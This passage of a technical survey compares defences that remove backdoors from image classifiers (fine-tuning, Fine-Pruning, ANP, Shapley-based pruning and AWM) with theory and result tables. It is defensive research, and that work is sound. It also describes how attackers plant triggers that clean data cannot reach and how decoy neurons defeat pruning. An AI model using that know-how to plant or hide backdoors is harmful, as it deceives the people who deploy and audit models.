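Wu and Wang give two reasons for the accuracy loss at 0.02. Large steps may destroy features that the network learned from the full training set, and the features it then learns from a few hundred images work poorly on new images. Suppose most of the 50 frogs in a clean set sit on green leaves. A large update can then make the network treat green as evidence of a frog, which lowers the loss on the clean set but causes mistakes on green pictures without frogs.

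In *REFIT*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) tracked this process as the learning rate rose, using networks with watermarks, which are backdoors that owners plant to prove ownership later. They fine-tuned the networks on 20% of the training data, starting at a rate of 0.00001 and doubling it every 20 epochs (passes through the data). Almost nothing changed up to a rate of about 0.001. Changes became noticeable at around 0.005, and removing the watermark required an even higher rate.

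After each doubling, ordinary accuracy dropped and then recovered over the next 20 epochs, while the network's memory of the watermark kept weakening. The large steps had disturbed both, but the clean data could restore only the ordinary behaviour. The extent of that recovery depends on the amount of clean data. With 20% of CIFAR-100 (10,000 images), removing the watermark could still reduce test accuracy by 5%. Chen and her co-authors attribute this loss to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it trains on something new.

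Theory from 2026 also links forgetting to the learning rate. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives a limit on how much a network can forget in one step, which is proportional to

learning rate × √(current training loss)

Doubling the learning rate doubles this limit. If the larger steps also make the training loss quadruple for a while, the limit doubles again. The network may later recover some of what it loses, as it did in the watermark experiment. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) found that a transformer learning new facts forgot more at a higher learning rate, but recovered part of what it had forgotten once it had learned the new facts.

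Fine-tuning can damage a network's old features even when the loss on the clean set is low. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) used a small network whose ideal weights were known. Twenty neurons started at those weights and one more started near zero. The network then trained on 4,000 examples with 500 inputs each. Full fine-tuning distorted the 20 good neurons from the beginning and did worse on new examples, although its training loss fell close to zero.

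The same trade-off appears outside image classification. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned backdoored world models, learned simulators that predict the result of an action. A separate controller practises inside the simulator. They also fine-tuned healthy world models, which most tests of repair leave out. The table shows the controller's score without / with the trigger. A large drop means the backdoor still works.

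| Clean data | Learning rate | Backdoored model | Healthy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.0001 | 952 / 17 | 957 / 955 |
| Full | 0.001 | 811 / 65 | 863 / 846 |
| Full | 0.003 | 648 / 670 | 156 / 121 |
| Reduced | 0.0001 | 964 / 49 | 957 / 954 |
| Reduced | 0.001 | 959 / 120 | 890 / 865 |
| Reduced | 0.003 | 52 / 59 | 51 / 43 |

At the lowest rate, the models kept both their scores and the backdoor. At the highest rate, the trigger stopped working, but with less data this was only because the controller could no longer do the task at all. Fine-tuning damaged the healthy models just as badly, so the backdoor is not the cause. Individual results look noisy. With full data, a healthy model fell to 156 while a backdoored one kept 648, and it is hard to see why. At the middle rate, the backdoored model kept more of its score with less data than with full data, which resembles Wu and Wang's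 odd result with 5,000 images.

A backdoored network might also lose more accuracy than a healthy one from the same fine-tuning because it starts from a "sharper" minimum, where the loss rises more steeply in some directions around the trained weights. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024) measured sharper minima in backdoored image networks than in healthy ones. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) found that language models starting from sharp minima forget more when fine-tuned at high learning rates. The table above doesn't settle the question, because the backdoored model scored worse than the healthy one in some cells and better in others.

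### A linear example

A hypothetical linear model illustrates how the damage depends on both the number of examples and the number of weights. The model predicts a number by multiplying each of d features by a weight and adding up the results. Its weights start out exactly right. A defender then refits all of them to n examples, choosing the weights with the smallest squared error. The labels contain random noise with variance s², and the features are independent standard Gaussian variables (bell-curve distributed with mean 0 and variance 1).

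Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, prove an exact formula for the error of such a fit. When n is greater than d + 1, the refit adds this much expected squared error on new inputs:

added error = s²d / (n − d − 1)

With d = 100, this error is 0.25s² for 500 examples and 5.3s² for 120. The model was perfect before the refit, so the refit caused all of it. Starting from good weights doesn't help, because the n examples have only one best fit and the refit reaches it from any starting point. Each weight fits a little of the noise, and it fits more when there are fewer examples per weight.

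If the defender refits only ten weights and leaves the other 90 at their correct values, the added error is 0.02s² with 500 examples and 0.09s² with 120. In this setting, tuning fewer weights greatly reduces this error, especially when data are scarce.

In a real network, "noise" means anything about the labels that the network's general features can't account for, even when every label in the clean set is correct. An example is the labels of the 31 or so images out of 500 that the network gets wrong. A network refitted to classify all of those images correctly has to use peculiarities of those particular images.

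### A trigger that clean data cannot reach

Now give the linear model one more feature, z, which equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Its weight v is large, so the trigger changes the prediction. On n clean examples, the loss is

L = (1/2n) Σ (w·xᵢ + v zᵢ − yᵢ)²

and its slope with respect to v is

∂L/∂v = (1/n) Σ (w·xᵢ + v zᵢ − yᵢ) zᵢ

Every zᵢ in the clean set is zero, so the slope with respect to v is zero too. Gradient descent therefore leaves v at the value the attacker set, regardless of the learning rate or the number of clean examples. The other weights may still get better or worse.

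Attackers can arrange something like this in practice, at least against linear classifiers. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) considers data that occupy only some of the available directions, and a trigger that points in a direction where clean data are always zero. It proves that, given enough poisoned examples, a learner that fits its training set will be accurate on clean inputs and will give triggered inputs the attacker's chosen label. The attack depends on the number of poisoned examples, so their share of a large training set can be tiny. If there are many more directions than the clean data occupy, a randomly chosen trigger is very likely to work, and the attacker doesn't have to know what the clean data look like.

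Weight decay, a common training setting, does affect v. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, regardless of the data, and training on the clean data then restores the weights needed to fit them. But v shrinks slowly. At a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.0005, 2,000 steps of plain gradient descent reduce it by about 1%. With momentum of 0.9, which carries most of each step over into the next, the reduction is about 10%.

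Fine-tuning probably works against backdoors because deep networks use some of the same weights for triggers and ordinary inputs. The weights that respond to a black-and-white checkerboard trigger also respond to edges in normal photographs, so training on clean images changes them and weakens the backdoor as a side effect. Larger changes are more likely to break the backdoor, but they also disturb more of what the network has learned about ordinary inputs.

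*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) describes a similar limit for linear networks with a layer of learned features. Fine-tuning changes those features only in directions that the training inputs cover. Five hundred images can cover at most 500 of the 3,072 directions in a CIFAR-10 image (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). The final layer adapts to the changed features, so the network can give wrong outputs for inputs that rely on the unchanged ones. The paper's result concerns inputs unlike the training data, but a small clean set also misses many directions that ordinary inputs use.

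### When more weights do less harm

The linear example seems to say that a network with 11 million weights should be ruined by 500 images. But the formula s²d/(n − d − 1) only holds while there are more examples than weights. Once d is larger than n, many sets of weights fit all the examples exactly, noise included. Gradient descent from the correct starting weights reaches the exact fit that is nearest to them. For d greater than n + 1, the theorem that Belkin and colleagues prove then gives

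added error = s²n / (d − n − 1)

which gets smaller as d grows. With 500 examples, the two formulas give:

| Weights tuned | Added error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02s² |
| 100 | 0.25s² |
| 400 | 4.0s² |
| 490 | 54s² |
| 510 | 56s² |
| 600 | 5.1s² |
| 1,000 | 1.0s² |
| 10,000 | 0.05s² |

Tuning does the most harm when the number of tuned weights is close to the number of examples. With about 100 examples, tuning 10,000 weights does less harm than tuning 100, because the model can fit each noisy label with a tiny adjustment spread over thousands of features, and that adjustment is unlikely to change the output much on a new input.

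This benefit depends on a good starting point. If the same model had started from zero, it would have had an additional error of (1 − n/d) times the squared length of the correct weight vector. With 500 examples (n) and 10,000 weights (d), that is 95% of what it had to learn. In this example, a defender with little data does far better to repair a model than to train a new one.

The number of weights matters in both formulas only because it affects how far the weights move. In this model the added error is exactly the squared distance between the old weights and the new ones. If the features are independent but have different variances λⱼ, and Δⱼ is the change in weight j, it becomes

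added error = Σ λⱼ Δⱼ²

So the direction in which the weights move matters too. Changing a weight by 0.1 adds 0.25 to the error if its feature has a variance of 25, but only one millionth if the variance is 0.0001. The trigger feature has zero variance on clean data, so a defender could delete its weight without reducing clean accuracy, but can't tell from clean data which weight it is.

These formulas don't hold for deep networks, whose features are neither independent nor fixed. But experiments on deep networks also suggest that the number of tuned weights poorly predicts the effects of fine-tuning. Min and colleagues reset the final layer of ResNet-18 to random values, froze it, and trained everything else. On CIFAR-10 that layer has only about 5,000 of the network's 11 million weights, so they trained almost as many weights as in full fine-tuning. Compared with full fine-tuning, the average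 attack success rate fell from 74.36% to 15.11%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.61% to 91.81%. The random final layer had forced the other layers to change their features much more.

*Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026) examined how a network's outputs on old examples shift when it learns a new task. On versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 split into successive tasks, between one and six independent directions of change accounted for 50% to 90% of the forgetting. Protecting a few such directions could therefore preserve more accuracy than freezing many weights chosen without regard to them.

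Methods that tune fewer parameters can still have an advantage. ANP learns one mask per neuron, and it lost an average of only 1.47 points of accuracy in Wu and Wang's test with 500 images. But these masks can only switch off existing features, not add new ones, so their small number may not be the main reason accuracy fell so little.

### A proof that fine-tuning works, and where it breaks down

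*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2023) proves that fine-tuning on clean data is certain to remove a backdoor if the model's loss is smooth and strongly convex. A strongly convex loss is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point and an upward curve of at least some amount σ in every direction.

The attacker in their theorem trains on a mixture of poisoned and clean data:

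L_mix = α L_poison + (1 − α) L_clean

Here α is the poison rate. The backdoored model θ_mix sits at the bottom of the mixed bowl, and the model that the defender wants, θ*, sits at the bottom of the clean one. If both bowls have the same minimum curvature σ, the distance between the two models is at most

α ‖∇L_poison(θ*)‖ / σ

where ‖∇L_poison(θ*)‖ is the steepness of the poison loss at θ*. Fine-tuning on clean data then rolls the model down the clean bowl. With a learning rate of 1/(σt) at step t, which starts high and shrinks, it comes within a distance ε of θ* after about αγ/(εσ) steps, where γ limits how abruptly the slope of the poison loss can change. By this bound, a poison rate of 10% needs twice as many steps as 5%.

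The trigger in the linear example violates the theorem's main assumption. The clean loss is flat in the direction of v, so its minimum curvature is zero and the learning rate 1/(σt) is undefined. The loss also has no single lowest point, because every value of v fits the clean data equally well. A deep network with many more weights than clean examples also has flat directions, and its loss can have many separate low points. Wei and colleagues found fine-tuned networks in a region where both the clean loss and the backdoor loss are low. Under the theorem's assumptions, that region could not trap a model.

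The theorem also has no term for the size of the clean set. It takes L_clean to be the average loss over all clean inputs, but a defender with 500 images can only lower the loss on those 500, which reaches its minimum at different weights. In the linear example, when there are more examples (n) than weights (d), the expected squared distance between the two minima is s²d/(n − d − 1), and extra training steps don't reduce it.

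Li and colleagues had far more data than that in their experiments. They trained small ResNets on half of the CIFAR-10 training set, then updated them on images from the other half, gradually shifting the colours. The backdoors faded over successive updates, as the theorem predicts, and faster at higher learning rates. When they raised the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 and kept it there, the attack success rate fell below 50% after one update, but clean accuracy after 15 updates dropped from 92% to 60%.

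As the poison rate rose, backdoors at first survived more updates, but beyond a certain point they survived fewer and eventually none, which is not what the theorem predicts. Min and colleagues saw part of the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where plain fine-tuning removed BadNets at poison rates of 10% and 20% but not at 5% or below. When they plotted the features of networks with the Blend backdoor, triggered images formed their own cluster at a 10% poison rate but were mixed in with clean images of the target class at 1%. They argue that a separate cluster is easier to detach from the attacker's label.

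In the linear example, by contrast, complete separation protects the trigger. The two results are compatible if the separate cluster in a deep network still relies on some features that clean images also activate, because clean data can then change the weights attached to those features.

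## How does pruning a few neurons remove a backdoor, and how much accuracy does it save?

If a trigger works through neurons that ordinary inputs hardly use, a defender can switch those neurons off and lose little accuracy, but they are hard to find without knowing the trigger.

### Removing the quiet neurons

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, looked for neurons that stay quiet on clean inputs. Their method has four steps:

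1. Run the clean set through the network and record the average output of every neuron in the last convolutional layer. In such a layer, "neuron" means a whole channel.
2. Switch off the neuron with the lowest average, then the next lowest, and so on.
3. Stop when accuracy on the clean set falls below a chosen limit.
4. Fine-tune what remains on the clean set.

Liu and colleagues first tried pruning without step 4 on three backdoored networks. The networks were a face recogniser triggered by a pair of sunglasses, a spoken-digit recogniser triggered by a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign detector triggered by a Post-it note. Removing the least active neurons changed nothing, because neither clean nor triggered inputs activated them. The attack success rate dropped sharply once they had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons, while accuracy was still close to its original level. When they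 stopped at an accuracy loss of 4%, the attack success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for signs.

An attacker who expects this defence can defeat it. Liu and colleagues trained a clean network, pruned its quiet neurons and trained the rest on poisoned data, so that the backdoor had to share neurons with the ordinary task. They then put the pruned neurons back as decoys, with lower biases to keep them quiet. A defender who prunes this network removes the decoys first, and the backdoor survives. On the face network, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time the trigger stopped working. On the speech network, reducing the attack success rate to 13% lowered accuracy by 55% instead of 4%.

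Fine-tuning helps when the backdoor shares neurons with clean inputs, because training on clean inputs changes those neurons. Against an ordinary attack, pruning removes the neurons that clean inputs barely activate, which fine-tuning would leave unchanged. On the speech network, fine-tuning alone left attack success rates of 43.5% for the ordinary attack and 52% for the one with decoys, while combining it with pruning left 2% and 0%. The sign detector was harder to repair, with success rates of 29% and 37% remaining after the combined method. Accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points in any test.

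Fine-Pruning did less well in later tests, even against attackers who did not try to evade pruning. Using 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, Wu and Wang found that it left attack success rates of 65.39% for Blend, and 20.73% and 32.36% for the two versions of Input-Aware. In these networks, the backdoor may rely on neurons that ordinary inputs also activate, or it may depend on earlier layers, which Fine-Pruning never prunes.

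Pruning worked even less well on object detectors. Dunnett and colleagues pruned between 10% and 90% of neurons and found no setting that both removed the backdoor and left a usable detector. In three detector designs, the attack success rate fell below 50%, but only after performance on clean images had collapsed. Pruning raised the success rate of attacks that make objects disappear, which is unsurprising because a damaged detector misses objects anyway.

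### Provoking the backdoor without the trigger

Wu and Wang's method, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), looks for neurons that cause errors when their weights change slightly. It grew out of an experiment in which they scaled each neuron's weights and bias up or down, within a limit, to make a network misclassify images without the trigger. Backdoored networks made more mistakes than healthy ones under the same limit, and assigned most of the misclassified images to the target class.

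BadNets poisoning also gives the network extra images labelled "plane", which might have caused the bias towards planes. Wu and Wang checked this by training a healthy network on equally unbalanced data. It made about as many mistakes as the other healthy network.

A small change to a neuron can activate a backdoor without the trigger. Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, w·h + b), where h is the output of the previous layer, and that on a clean image w·h is 3.0 and b is −3.2, so the neuron outputs zero. Increasing the weights by 40% and shrinking the bias by 40% gives 4.2 − 1.92, so the neuron outputs 2.28. If the neuron carries the backdoor, this output pushes the network towards the target class, as it would if the trigger were present.

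ANP then looks for masks that make the network resistant to such changes. It solves

min over m ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ of { α L(m⊙w, b) + (1 − α) max over δ, ξ ∈ [−ε, ε]ⁿ of L((m + δ)⊙w, (1 + ξ)⊙b) }

- n is the number of neurons, and m holds one mask for each.
- w and b are the network's weights and biases, which stay fixed.
- ⊙ multiplies all the weights of a neuron, or its bias, by that neuron's own number.
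- L is the average loss on the clean set.
- δ and ξ are the relative changes to weights and biases, and ε limits their size. Wu and Wang set ε to 0.4.
- α sets how much ordinary accuracy counts against resistance to the changes. They set it to 0.2.

The worst-case change can multiply a neuron's weights by 1.4 when its mask is 1, but by at most 0.4 when its mask is 0. Lowering the mask of a sensitive neuron therefore limits the damage it can do, while the α term discourages low masks on neurons that the network needs.

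The computation runs as follows:

1. Set every mask to 1.
2. Take a batch of clean images and give every neuron random changes δ and ξ between −ε and ε.
3. Move each change by ε in the direction that raises the loss, then cut back any that exceed the limit.
4. Hold the changes fixed and adjust the masks to lower the combined loss, keeping them between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 2,000 batches.
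6. Set masks below 0.2 to 0 and all the others to 1.

The last step restores the surviving neurons' original weights. ANP does no fine-tuning, and it keeps the pruned neurons' biases to avoid further harm to accuracy.

Batch normalisation would cancel any scaling that ANP applied to a channel's weights and bias. If ANP multiplied both by 1.4, the normalisation would shrink the signal back to its standard spread, and the output would not change. Wu and Wang therefore apply both the changes and the masks to the learned scale and shift that come after the normalisation.

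### Is it enough to have few masks?

Wu and Wang say that ANP can work with 1% of the clean data because it learns so few values. With ResNet-18 and 500 images, it learns about ten masks per image (4,810 in all) instead of about 22,000 weights per image.

The counting argument is weak on its own. In the linear example, tuning 4,810 weights on 500 examples adds an error of about 0.12s², far more than tuning 11 million would. Having few masks also doesn't determine which neurons ANP should turn down.

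Wu and Wang's ablation supports this doubt. They set α to 1, which removes the perturbation but keeps the same masks, and ran the method on a BadNets network. The attack success rate stayed high throughout, and no mask came close to 0. They then pruned neurons, starting with those with the lowest mask values. Pruning more than 5% of the neurons removed the backdoor with or without the perturbation. Without the perturbation, accuracy also fell significantly, because the neurons with the lowest mask values included useful ones as well as backdoor ones.

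The perturbation must also be the right strength. Wu and Wang varied its limit and the number of steps used to find it, with 500 clean images and the Blend attack. Each cell gives the number of neurons pruned / the remaining attack success rate.

| Limit ε | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 159 / 65.19% | 188 / 13.40% | 235 / 1.06% | 259 / 0.90% |
| 0.4 | 233 / 0.46% | 239 / 1.30% | 281 / 5.30% | 296 / 31.34% |

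With the larger perturbation limit, the backdoor still worked after ANP pruned 296 neurons, whereas pruning 233 with the smaller limit had almost eliminated it. According to Wu and Wang, a very strong perturbation makes too many neurons look suspicious, so ANP can no longer pick out the ones responsible for the backdoor.

### Results with 5,000, 500 and 50 images

Wu and Wang compared ANP with Fine-Pruning and mode connectivity repair, a 2020 method. Mode connectivity repair finds a curve through weight space that links two backdoored networks, then uses a network from partway along it. Like full fine-tuning, it changes weights throughout the network.

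The next table averages their results over the same six attacks on ResNet-18. Each cell gives the clean accuracy lost / the attack success rate left (ideally 0%).

| Clean images | ANP | Fine-Pruning | Mode connectivity repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.5 points / 1.9% | 7.2 points / 2.2% | 5.7 points / 8.8% |
| 500 | 1.47 points / 1.2% | 2.00 points / 21.3% | 7.70 points / 16.3% |
| 50 | 6.5 points / 2.1% | 3.6 points / 34.2% | 12.9 points / 32.8% |

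With 500 images, ANP lowered the average attack success rate by 96.44 points, mode connectivity repair by 81.26 and Fine-Pruning by 76.33. Fine-tuning at the higher learning rate came close to ANP on this measure but lost 7.04 points of accuracy. ANP outperformed Fine-Pruning mostly in removing backdoors. Their accuracy losses differed by half a point, and on BadNets Fine-Pruning was more accurate, at 92.18% compared with 90.20% for ANP.

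With 50 images, ANP lost more accuracy than Fine-Pruning, but Fine-Pruning left Blend's attack success rate at 99.95%. ANP was also less consistent against Blend, leaving an average success rate of 5.70% with a standard deviation of 8.87 points over five runs. The figures for mode connectivity repair need some caution because its accuracy against SIG is listed as 85.88 ± 0.56 at all three budgets, which looks like a copying error.

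ANP may succeed partly because it searches every layer. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, Wu and Wang reduced the attack success rate to 0.43% by pruning two of the 48 convolutional neurons, and accuracy stayed at 99.04%. When they restricted ANP to the fully connected layer, it pruned 150 of 512 neurons, left the rate at 4.42% and reduced accuracy to 92.48%. They suspect that networks recognise simple triggers in their early layers.

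Researchers have since reused ANP's combination of a worst-case search and learned masks. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025), for example, uses masks and also changes the weights.

### Scoring neurons with Shapley values

Testing neurons one at a time can miss a backdoor. If either of two neurons is enough to make the trigger work, switching off just one doesn't disable the backdoor, so both neurons look harmless.

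Guan, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation*, addressed this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among players who cooperate. They remove neurons one after another in a random order and record how far the attack success rate drops as each one goes. A neuron's score is its average drop over all possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ over orders O of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

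Here S is the set of neurons that come after neuron i in the order O, and v is the attack success rate when only the listed neurons are active. In the example with two neurons, removing the last one lowers the attack success rate by 100 points. Each neuron is last in half of the orders, so each scores 50.

Even a small network has far too many possible removal orders to try them all, so Guan and colleagues sample 50. They abandon an order once the attack success rate falls below a limit such as 20%. In later orders, they tend to remove the highest-scoring neurons early, so they measure those neurons more often. To check this shortcut, they compared it with an estimate from 5,000 orders. Of the 50 neurons the shortcut ranked highest, 46 were in the top 70 of the longer estimate.

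Measuring the attack success rate requires a trigger, so Guan and colleagues reconstruct one. For each class, they search for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign clean images to that class. A backdoor gives the network a shortcut to the target class, so the pattern for that class should be unusually small. After pruning, they fine-tune the network on the clean images they have.

The table shows some of their results at the smallest budgets, as clean accuracy / attack success rate in per cent.

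| Attack and dataset | Clean images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, MNIST | 10 | 99.02 / 100.00 | 98.99 / 0.34 |
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 86.05 / 99.57 | 85.63 / 0.06 |
| BadNets, GTSRB | 43 | 97.03 / 99.60 | 96.94 / 0.49 |
| WaNet, GTSRB | 43 | 98.21 / 98.10 | 97.54 / 0.93 |
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | none | 86.51 / 100.00 | 83.04 / 0.90 |
| BadNets, CIFAR-100 | none | 62.08 / 99.98 | 59.51 / 0.89 |

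In ten tests with one image per class, Guan and colleagues' largest accuracy loss was 2.92 points, for a ResNet-18 trained on GTSRB. Fine-Pruning reduced that network's accuracy from 95.17% to 17.03%. It removed about 25% of neurons, compared with about 1% for Guan and colleagues, and 43 images are far too few to retrain a network after removing that many.

For the tests without clean data, Guan and colleagues generated substitute images from the network. They searched for images that reproduce the average and spread of the signals seen in training, which batch normalisation layers store. They also scored each neuron's contribution to ordinary accuracy, so that they could prune neurons that mattered to the backdoor but contributed little to that accuracy.

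The method depends on the reconstructed trigger, and Wu and Wang argue that reconstruction is infeasible for newer triggers that vary between images or look natural. Guan and colleagues had more encouraging results. Their reconstructed patterns differed from the real triggers in shape and colour, yet using the real trigger instead gave almost the same result on CIFAR-10, with 85.66% accuracy and 0.03% attack success. The method also worked against WaNet and Input-Aware, whose triggers have no fixed pattern. But they were testing their own method, and a defender can't compare a reconstructed trigger with the real one.

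### Deciding how much to prune

A defender has to decide when to stop pruning without seeing the attack success rate. Wu and Wang found that ANP thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5 worked against BadNets on four network designs. Pruning a fixed percentage of neurons would not have worked as well, because ResNet-18 needed about 5% pruned, and MobileNet-V2, a smaller network, lost a lot of accuracy beyond that. MobileNet-V2 also needed a lower perturbation limit, 0.2 instead of 0.4. Wu and Wang suggest that defenders tune such settings on an attack they plant themselves.

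Some published results for ANP use information that defenders don't have. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, found that BackdoorBench's version tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the lowest attack success rate on the test set, provided accuracy stays within 10% of its original value. They compared this with pruning as much as the same accuracy limit allows, which a real defender could do.

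On backdoored networks, the two rules gave the same threshold in 97 of 110 runs. Their results differed on nearly clean networks, which were trained on at most ten poisoned images and had no working backdoor. With the BadNets training set-up, ANP lowered these networks' accuracy by 2.49 points under BackdoorBench's rule and 6.44 under the realistic one. BackdoorBench's rule often prunes very little when there is no attack to suppress. The realistic rule lowers accuracy partly by design, since it prunes until accuracy has fallen by the allowed amount. Wu and Wang's fixed threshold of 0.2 might lower it less.

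The accuracy limit probably also explains an odd pattern in Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks through Gradient-Based Model Pruning*. They ran BackdoorBench's ANP and Fine-Pruning on CIFAR-10 with a variant of ResNet-18 and four attacks: BadNets, Blend, a smooth low-frequency pattern, and BPP, which reduces the number of colours in an image. The averages over the four attacks are:

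| Clean images per class | ANP: accuracy lost | ANP: attack success left | Fine-Pruning: accuracy lost | Fine-Pruning: attack success left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.9 points | 21.4% | 9.5 points | 27.2% |
| 10 | 7.1 points | 3.6% | 3.9 points | 28.8% |
| 100 | 6.6 points | 1.0% | 0.7 points | 24.5% |

More clean data made ANP much better at removing backdoors but hardly changed its accuracy loss, which is expected if the rule is to prune until that loss nears the limit. For Fine-Pruning, the extra data restored accuracy but barely affected how well it removed backdoors. Its results also varied widely around the average. With 100 images per class, the attack success rate after Fine-Pruning was 0.85% for BadNets and 50.47% for BPP.

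Xu and colleagues also found that Fine-Pruning loses less accuracy when it has more clean data. When they pruned 30% of neurons from healthy CIFAR-10 networks and then fine-tuned, the networks lost 3.79 points of accuracy with 1% of the clean data, 2.17 with 5% and 0.28 with all of it. Backdoored networks lost almost exactly as much, so nearly all of the loss comes from pruning and retraining with little data rather than from removing a backdoor. Wu and Wang saw the opposite trend between 500 and 5,000 images. This may be partly because they trained for a fixed number of steps, while Xu and colleagues used a fixed number of passes through the data.

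### Small networks and very small clean sets

ANP works poorly on small networks because it removes whole channels. Chai and Chen found no threshold for their small VGG that gave both high accuracy and a low attack success rate. The perturbation was also less informative on that network, because it pushed the network's mistakes less clearly towards the target class. In Dunnett and colleagues' 2024 tests on the much larger VGG-19, with ten images per class, ANP left BadNets with a 1.86% attack success rate, while accuracy fell from 90.55% to 83.52%. These results suggest that the VGG design itself doesn't cause the problem.

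The same clue disappears when there are too few clean images. Chai and Chen planted a BadNets backdoor in ResNet-18 and perturbed its neurons using clean sets of different sizes. With enough images, the perturbed network chose the target class far more often than any other, but with ten, its predictions were spread fairly evenly over the classes, so the neurons that ANP found were no longer specific to the backdoor. Pruning them reduced accuracy from 87.83% to 60.35% and left an attack success rate of 32.83%, where about 10% is ideal. Another run in the paper ended with 53.26% accuracy and a 34.38% attack success rate.

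According to *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, newer methods that use only clean data still have limited success in identifying backdoor neurons, the ones whose outputs the trigger changes most. Guan and colleagues succeeded with ten CIFAR-10 images, but they had first reconstructed a trigger, which let them measure directly how much each neuron contributed to the attack.

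## Can one clean image per class be enough?

Guan and colleagues removed backdoors with one clean image per class and lost little accuracy, but they first had to reconstruct a trigger for every possible target class. Two other methods avoid that step. Adversarial Weight Masking (AWM) simulates a single trigger without knowing the target class. *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024) introduced Neural Mask Fine-Tuning (NFT), which doesn't simulate a trigger. In their developers' tests, both methods removed most backdoors from CIFAR-10 networks with ten images, but clean accuracy fell by 9 to 21 points.

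### Shrinking the weights that respond to a simulated trigger

AWM grew out of ANP's failure with ten images, when perturbing the neurons no longer pointed to the target class. Chai and Chen perturb the images instead. AWM looks for a pattern that makes the network misclassify clean images, then shrinks the weights that let the pattern work. It solves

min over m ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ of { α L(x; m⊙θ) + β max over ‖Δ‖₁ ≤ τ of L(x + Δ; m⊙θ) + γ‖m‖₁ }

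- θ holds the network's d weights, which stay fixed, and m holds one mask for each weight.
- L is the average loss on the clean set.
- Δ is the simulated trigger, the same for every image. ‖Δ‖₁ adds up the sizes of all its changes to pixel values, and τ limits that total.
- α and β, set to 0.9 and 0.1, balance accuracy on ordinary images against accuracy on images with Δ.
- γ, set to 10⁻⁸, adds a small penalty that favours low masks.

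The computation runs as follows:

1. Set every mask to 1.
2. Start with a blank Δ and take ten steps that raise the loss on the clean images.
3. If Δ exceeds the limit τ, scale the whole pattern down to fit.
4. Hold Δ fixed and take ten steps on the masks to lower the combined loss, keeping every mask between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 100 times.

The published pseudocode has the signs of both updates reversed, presumably by mistake. Following it literally would make Δ harmless and the masks worse.

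The default limit τ is 1,000. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a limit of 3,000 would restrict almost nothing. Chai and Chen estimate that 1,000 allows large changes to about a quarter of the image, far more than most attackers need. The real Trojan-WM trigger, for example, totals only about 115.

AWM's success can't come from adjusting few parameters. It has one mask per weight, so it adjusts about as many numbers as full fine-tuning does. With ResNet-18 and ten images, it adjusts more than a million numbers per image.

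The limits on the masks are a more plausible explanation. A mask can only shrink a weight, so in the linear example with independent features the added error becomes

added error = Σ λⱼ (1 − mⱼ)² wⱼ²

At worst, all the masks fall to zero and the model loses everything it learned. An unrestricted refit can do more harm than that, as it did when the number of weights was close to the number of examples.

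The simulated trigger solves a different problem, which is that clean data never changed the trigger's weight v in the linear example because the trigger feature z was zero in every clean example. If Δ makes z non-zero, the loss depends on v, and lowering v's mask reduces the loss. The search for Δ is likely to activate z because doing so raises the loss effectively when v is large.

### AWM with ten images

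Chai and Chen drew one CIFAR-10 image per class at random and varied the ten images with random flips and crops. They used them to repair ResNet-18 networks that had been backdoored in five different ways. Each cell gives clean accuracy / attack success rate, in per cent. An attack success rate of about 10% is ideal here.

| Attack | Before repair | I-BAU | ANP | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 87.83 / 97.90 | 60.18 / 97.33 | 60.35 / 32.83 | 76.46 / 8.98 |
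| Trojan-SQ | 88.27 / 99.61 | 45.38 / 96.27 | 68.32 / 13.88 | 78.26 / 10.68 |
| Trojan-WM | 88.00 / 99.96 | 57.76 / 99.93 | 50.42 / 35.50 | 74.28 / 8.66 |
| l₀-inv | 88.23 / 100.0 | 69.26 / 95.81 | 63.42 / 22.46 | 69.94 / 10.18 |
| l₂-inv | 88.51 / 99.86 | 63.48 / 89.42 | 67.08 / 76.16 | 76.60 / 10.64 |

By Chai and Chen's 15% standard, AWM removed all five backdoors, ANP removed one, and I-BAU removed none. AWM lowered accuracy by an average of 13.1 points, though Chai and Chen describe the loss as minimal. On BadNets, the network's error rate on ordinary images almost doubled, from 12.17% to 23.54%.

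AWM reduced clean accuracy more on two smaller networks, ShuffleNet V2 and MobileNet V2. Chai and Chen tested it on each network with ten images against Blend, two versions of WaNet and a clean-label attack. AWM lowered every attack success rate to 13.38% or less, but clean accuracy fell by 13.1 to 21.0 points.

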